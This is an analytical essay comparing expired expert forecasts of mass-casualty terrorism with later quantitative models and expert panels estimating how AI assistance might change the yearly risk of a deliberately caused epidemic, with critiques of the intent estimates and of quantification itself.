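
To estimate the chance of a deliberate catastrophe, researchers have to combine how many people would try with how many could succeed. Some ask experts for one overall probability, so each expert combines the two in their head. Others estimate each part separately and multiply. The periods covered by the oldest forecasts have ended, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

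### Two forecasts that have expired

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons and national security, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives their estimates of the chance of four kinds of attack somewhere in the world within ten years.

| Attack within ten years | Median estimate | Average estimate |
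|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion, by terrorists or a government | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar put the combined chance of at least one such attack as high as 50 per cent over five years and 70 per cent over ten. None had happened by the time *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reviewed the survey, unless the chlorine bombings in Iraq count as major chemical attacks.

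Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictions poor. Ten years without the predicted event are only mild evidence of that, because a 70 per cent forecast leaves a 30 per cent chance that nothing happens. The record from 2005 to 2020 is stronger evidence, because if the chance had stayed at 50 per cent in every five-year period, the probability of three periods without the event would have been one in eight.

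The experts also disagreed so much that their average meant little. Their answers about nuclear, biological and chemical attacks within ten years ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and four of them thought a nuclear attack was certain. Booker and colleagues estimate that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8 per cent of the variation in the answers. The rest came from unrecorded differences between the respondents. An unusually large number of answers fell between 50 and 59 per cent, perhaps because people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

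Lugar wanted more spending on non-proliferation, and he and his staff chose whom to survey, which may have pushed the numbers up. He warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it and judged 105 of them uncritical, including 15 whose authors raised doubts about the survey but still used its numbers.

In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent made a more famous forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The WMD Commission (2010) later repeated the forecast and said the weapon was more likely to be biological.

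No mass-casualty attack of that kind followed, but the wording makes the forecast hard to score. Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that commissioner Henry Sokolski objected that the government estimate behind the forecast would have counted a single letter bomb that killed one person. In 2013 people posted letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama and other officials, and killed nobody. Whether the forecast was correct depends on whether it covered attacks like these or only a catastrophe.

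The forecast also had a condition that news reports could easily omit. The Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* quotes the full sentence, which applies only if the world fails to act "decisively and with greater urgency". If governments heeded the warning and prevented an attack, the forecast would look like a false alarm.

More recent forecasters avoid some of these problems by specifying a minimum number of deaths and a year, and many ask for a range as well as a single figure.

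### How the GovAI model works

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone actor or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti, who also worked on the Active Site trial, breaks the problem into parts. He wrote the report for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The model excludes states, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so it doesn't measure the whole danger from AI.

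His formula splits the terms of the standard harm formula more finely:

yearly chance of an epidemic ≈ people × share able × share not stopped × yearly rate of trying × chance of spread

Righetti multiplies the result by the number of deaths in such an epidemic to get expected deaths per year. He makes the calculation separately for three groups, because training affects both ability and, he thinks, willingness. He then repeats it for a scenario in which AI helps people considerably with both laboratory work and planning, without further safeguards. Where a value changes in that scenario, the table shows the new value after an arrow.

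| | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would not be caught or otherwise stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

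Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his derivation shows that the figures are the share who get through. Read that way, they reproduce his results. In the baseline, about 124,000 people could succeed: 20,000 biologists, 52,000 graduates and 52,000 others. Multiplying each group by its rate of trying gives about 0.008 attempts a year by people able to succeed. He assumes a 20 per cent chance that the disease then spreads widely, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 per cent. The same steps give about 1.1 per cent for the AI scenario.

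His published results differ a little because he drew each value at random from a range, many thousands of times, and reported the median outcome. The brackets show the range that contains 90 per cent of outcomes.

| Simulated result | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 [23,000–405,000] | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.05% [0.15–12.75%] |
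| Deaths per year | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,000–305,000] |

The estimates of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are yearly averages. A single epidemic would kill around 2.5 million people, a figure Righetti bases on natural epidemics. The two estimates are also medians across the simulations. The mean would be higher, probably several times higher, because a few simulations have enormous death tolls. A government weighing costs against benefits would normally want the mean.

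The share of people who are able depends partly on patience, since someone who keeps trying for a year will succeed more often than someone who gives up after a month. Righetti used evidence from past plots, in which between 5 and 45 per cent of plotters appear to have kept going for a year, and from a survey of specialists and forecasters, who thought that only about 5 per cent of people trying to cause an epidemic would persist that long. The model therefore accounts for the impatience that Amodei expects in many would-be attackers, but it assumes that AI only coaches them and doesn't do any of the work itself.

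### Where the estimate of intent comes from

The rate of trying is the model's estimate of serious destructive intent. Righetti defines trying as putting at least a month of effort in a given year into making a virus as a weapon. Nobody has counted such people, so he approached the rate in four ways:

- **Known plots.** The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed past cases and found about two science graduates who might have tried to cause an epidemic had they been able to. Righetti converts this to 0.01 per million per year.
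- **Other violence.** He guesses that attempts to cause an epidemic are about as frequent as publicly known attempts to assassinate an American president, which he puts at 0.1 per million.
- **Beliefs.** He multiplies the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs by the share of extremists in other areas who turn violent. This gives 0.00002 to 0.01 per million, which he treats as a minimum because he included only three ideologies.
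- **Survey answers.** Specialists and forecasters gave figures of up to 100 per million. Righetti treats these as a maximum and suspects that some people misread the question.

Righetti settled on 0.03 for graduates, about midway between the first two estimates on a logarithmic scale, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. The assassination figure looks too high because he divides 32 attempts by 400 million person-years, which Americans now live in little more than a year. They have lived nearly 20 billion since 1945, which would make the rate about 0.002 per million. Unless he meant a much narrower population, his estimate for graduates should probably be lower.

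A comparison with known plots supports the same conclusion. If 20 million graduates each year tried at a rate of 0.03 per million, there would have been about 18 attempts in 30 years, but only two are known. Righetti would answer that most attempts never become public. Public sources list about eight incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, while some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually had such plans. Difficulty may also have deterred many graduates from trying. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither comes with an estimate of how much of the gap it accounts for.

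Righetti's rates are also high compared with those of other forms of violence. His figure for people without a science degree is close to the rate at which Americans become public mass shooters, 0.013 per million. His figure for biologists is more than 20 times the mass shooter rate and not far below the rate at which airline pilots deliberately crash. Suicide explains much of what those pilots did, so it would be surprising if biologists tried to start an epidemic at nearly the same rate.

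Amodei suggests that the people most able to cause a catastrophe are the least likely to want one. Righetti assumes the reverse, that biologists are ten times as likely to try as other graduates. He reasons that they are more likely to try because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed, and he cites the suspicion that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters. Ivins is a single, uncertain case, but the assumption has a large effect on how much difference AI makes.

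### Why risk grows less than the number of able people

In the AI scenario, the number of able people grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk grows sevenfold. Almost all the newly able people are graduates and others with less training, whom Righetti considers much less likely to try. The number of able biologists only doubles. Using the point values, their share of the risk falls from about three-quarters in the baseline to a fifth in the AI scenario.

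In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for the two less trained groups because people who know that AI has greatly improved their chances may be more willing to try. If he had held that rate constant, the yearly chance in this scenario would be about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1, a fourfold increase over the baseline.

The direction of this adjustment is sensible, but its size is a guess. The yearly chance would be about 4.7 per cent if AI made less trained people ten times as willing instead of twice as willing, and it would stay at 0.7 per cent if learning about AI's abilities did not change anyone's willingness.

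The answer also depends heavily on how willing biologists are. Righetti's range is 0.03 to 3 per million. At the top of that range, the present yearly risk is about 1.2 per cent, and AI multiplies it by less than three. At the bottom, where biologists are no more willing than other graduates, the present yearly risk is about 0.05 per cent, and AI multiplies it by 17. If Amodei is right about skilled people, AI makes a bigger relative difference, although the total risk with AI is lower.

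Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to make their own estimates with the same model. Their medians were 0.1 per cent for the baseline and 0.6 per cent for the AI scenario. The agreement with his own estimates may partly reflect anchoring, because the participants had read a draft containing his reasoning. Individuals still differed so much that some of their 90 per cent ranges did not overlap.

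### What larger panels predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed more people without showing them Righetti's estimates. Its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the answers of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top forecasters, who estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

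The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, or to 1.25 per cent if AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

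On those figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. This forecast assumes conditions that do not hold today. The safeguards included a requirement that the most advanced models stay closed, but several developers now release capable open-weight models. The experts may also have assumed that governments would enforce the rules well.

AI had met the condition for the 1.5 per cent forecast before the institute published its survey results. In April 2025, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top virologists on the test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, reports that the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

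If the experts' forecast is taken literally, their estimate should then have risen to 1.5 per cent. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, some time after o3 had passed the test, the median estimate was still 0.3 per cent. This may be partly because the panels were different. Another likely reason is that experts who imagined AI passing the test in the future also imagined it being better at many other things. AI passed early, and passing turned out to be a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

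The later panel also forecast the results of the Active Site trial, and most members expected AI to help far more than it did. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 per cent of the internet group. The real figures were about 5 and 7 per cent. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40 and 30 per cent, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 16 and 8. Experts had underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory, so we can't correct their risk estimates by moving them all in one direction.

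After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The change was small partly because the trial was only one piece of evidence, and partly because "human-caused" includes accidents, such as laboratory leaks, which have little to do with novices' skills.

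The same definition helps to explain why a large gain in skill raised the forecast risk by much less. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 5 per cent of the internet group did. The median risk estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in skill roughly doubled the estimated risk. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents accounted for 0.2 percentage points of both estimates. The deliberate part would then have risen fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The forecasters did not give separate figures for accidental and deliberate risk, so their assumptions about intent are unknown.

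Righetti's 0.15 per cent and the panels' 0.2 or 0.3 do not confirm each other. Righetti counts only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups, but includes epidemics a tenth as deadly. He also used the institute's 2025 survey as one of his sources and recruited his five superforecasters from it.

### Changing intent and capability in turn

The next table uses Righetti's point values and his 20 per cent chance of spread. The columns vary how many people are able, and the rows vary how willing they are to try. Three rows replace his rates of trying with a single rate for everyone, taken from the evidence on mass violence. These three rates are the lowest the evidence allows, the rate of American mass shooters, and the highest the evidence allows.

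| Yearly rate of trying among people who are able | Baseline ability (124,000 people) | Ability in the AI scenario (1.13 million people) |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 billion | 0.0002% | 0.002% |
| 0.013 per million, as for US mass shooters | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Righetti's baseline rates | 0.16% | 0.7% |
| Righetti's rates in the AI scenario | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| One in a million | 2.5% | 20% |

Moving from the top row of the table to the bottom, which changes intent, multiplies the risk by about 10,000, while moving across the table, which changes capability, multiplies it by between four and ten. Intent is therefore the main reason for disagreement about how large the risk is, because we know so little about it. But intent probably won't change 10,000-fold in a few years, whereas AI could plausibly increase the number of capable people tenfold in that time, so capability is the main reason to expect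 the risk to change.

The mass shooters' row seems the most defensible upper estimate for most of the population. In that row, AI raises the yearly chance from one in 3,000 to about one in 340. That chance is lower than Righetti's, but still serious for an event that could kill millions.

Righetti ran a similar comparison for science graduates alone. Raising only the share who were able, from 1 to 10 per cent, left the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their rate of trying, to one in a million, about 33 times his baseline, left the median below 33,000. With both changes it passed 100,000, because the graduates who became able also became more likely to try. A technology that made people both more capable and more eager would be much more dangerous than one that had only one of those effects.

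Neither comparison shows whether the AI scenario has occurred. Righetti defined it by trial results, including one in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory. The Active Site trial found no such increase, and no comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models has appeared.

### Objections to putting numbers on such rare events

No one will be able to check these estimates soon. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent, so ten years without one would hardly help to decide between them. The Lugar survey was easier to test only because its estimates were so high.

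A single yearly rate also ignores that violence comes in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. But publicity does not always start a wave. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how much damage a virus can do, yet it does not seem to have increased al-Qaeda's or Islamic State's interest in biological weapons.

Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from much the same model. Righetti cites Bunn and Mueller, who used similar methods to estimate the probability of nuclear terrorism and got vastly different results. Multiplying estimates can make a forecast look more rigorous than it is, because the result is no more reliable than the weakest estimate, which here is the rate of attempts.

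Carpenter and colleagues make the more basic objection that a probability needs a defined event, and some of the harms AI could cause may be ones nobody has thought of. They also warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem. Righetti's model is open to both criticisms because it covers one kind of attack and bases its estimate of intent largely on people who lived when such attacks were far harder.

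Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios of catastrophe while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. The US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks, including a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Separating the teams should stop the writers from exaggerating the probability of their own scenarios, and they expect the process to reduce both excessive pessimism and complacency.

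This would probably produce a better list of things that could go wrong, and better estimates of what they would cost. I doubt it would improve the estimate of intent much. Underwriters can price hurricane risk because they have records of many hurricanes, but an underwriter estimating how many virologists want to start an epidemic would have to rely on the same few cases as Righetti.

A company that releases a model has decided, at least implicitly, that the risk is acceptable, even if it refuses to use numbers. OpenAI's safety framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti argues that his AI scenario meets this definition because it adds about 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. That conclusion depends on his assumptions about intent. If every rate of trying were a tenth of his figure,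 the same AI would add about 1,200 deaths a year, and whether it still qualified would depend on how the definition is interpreted.
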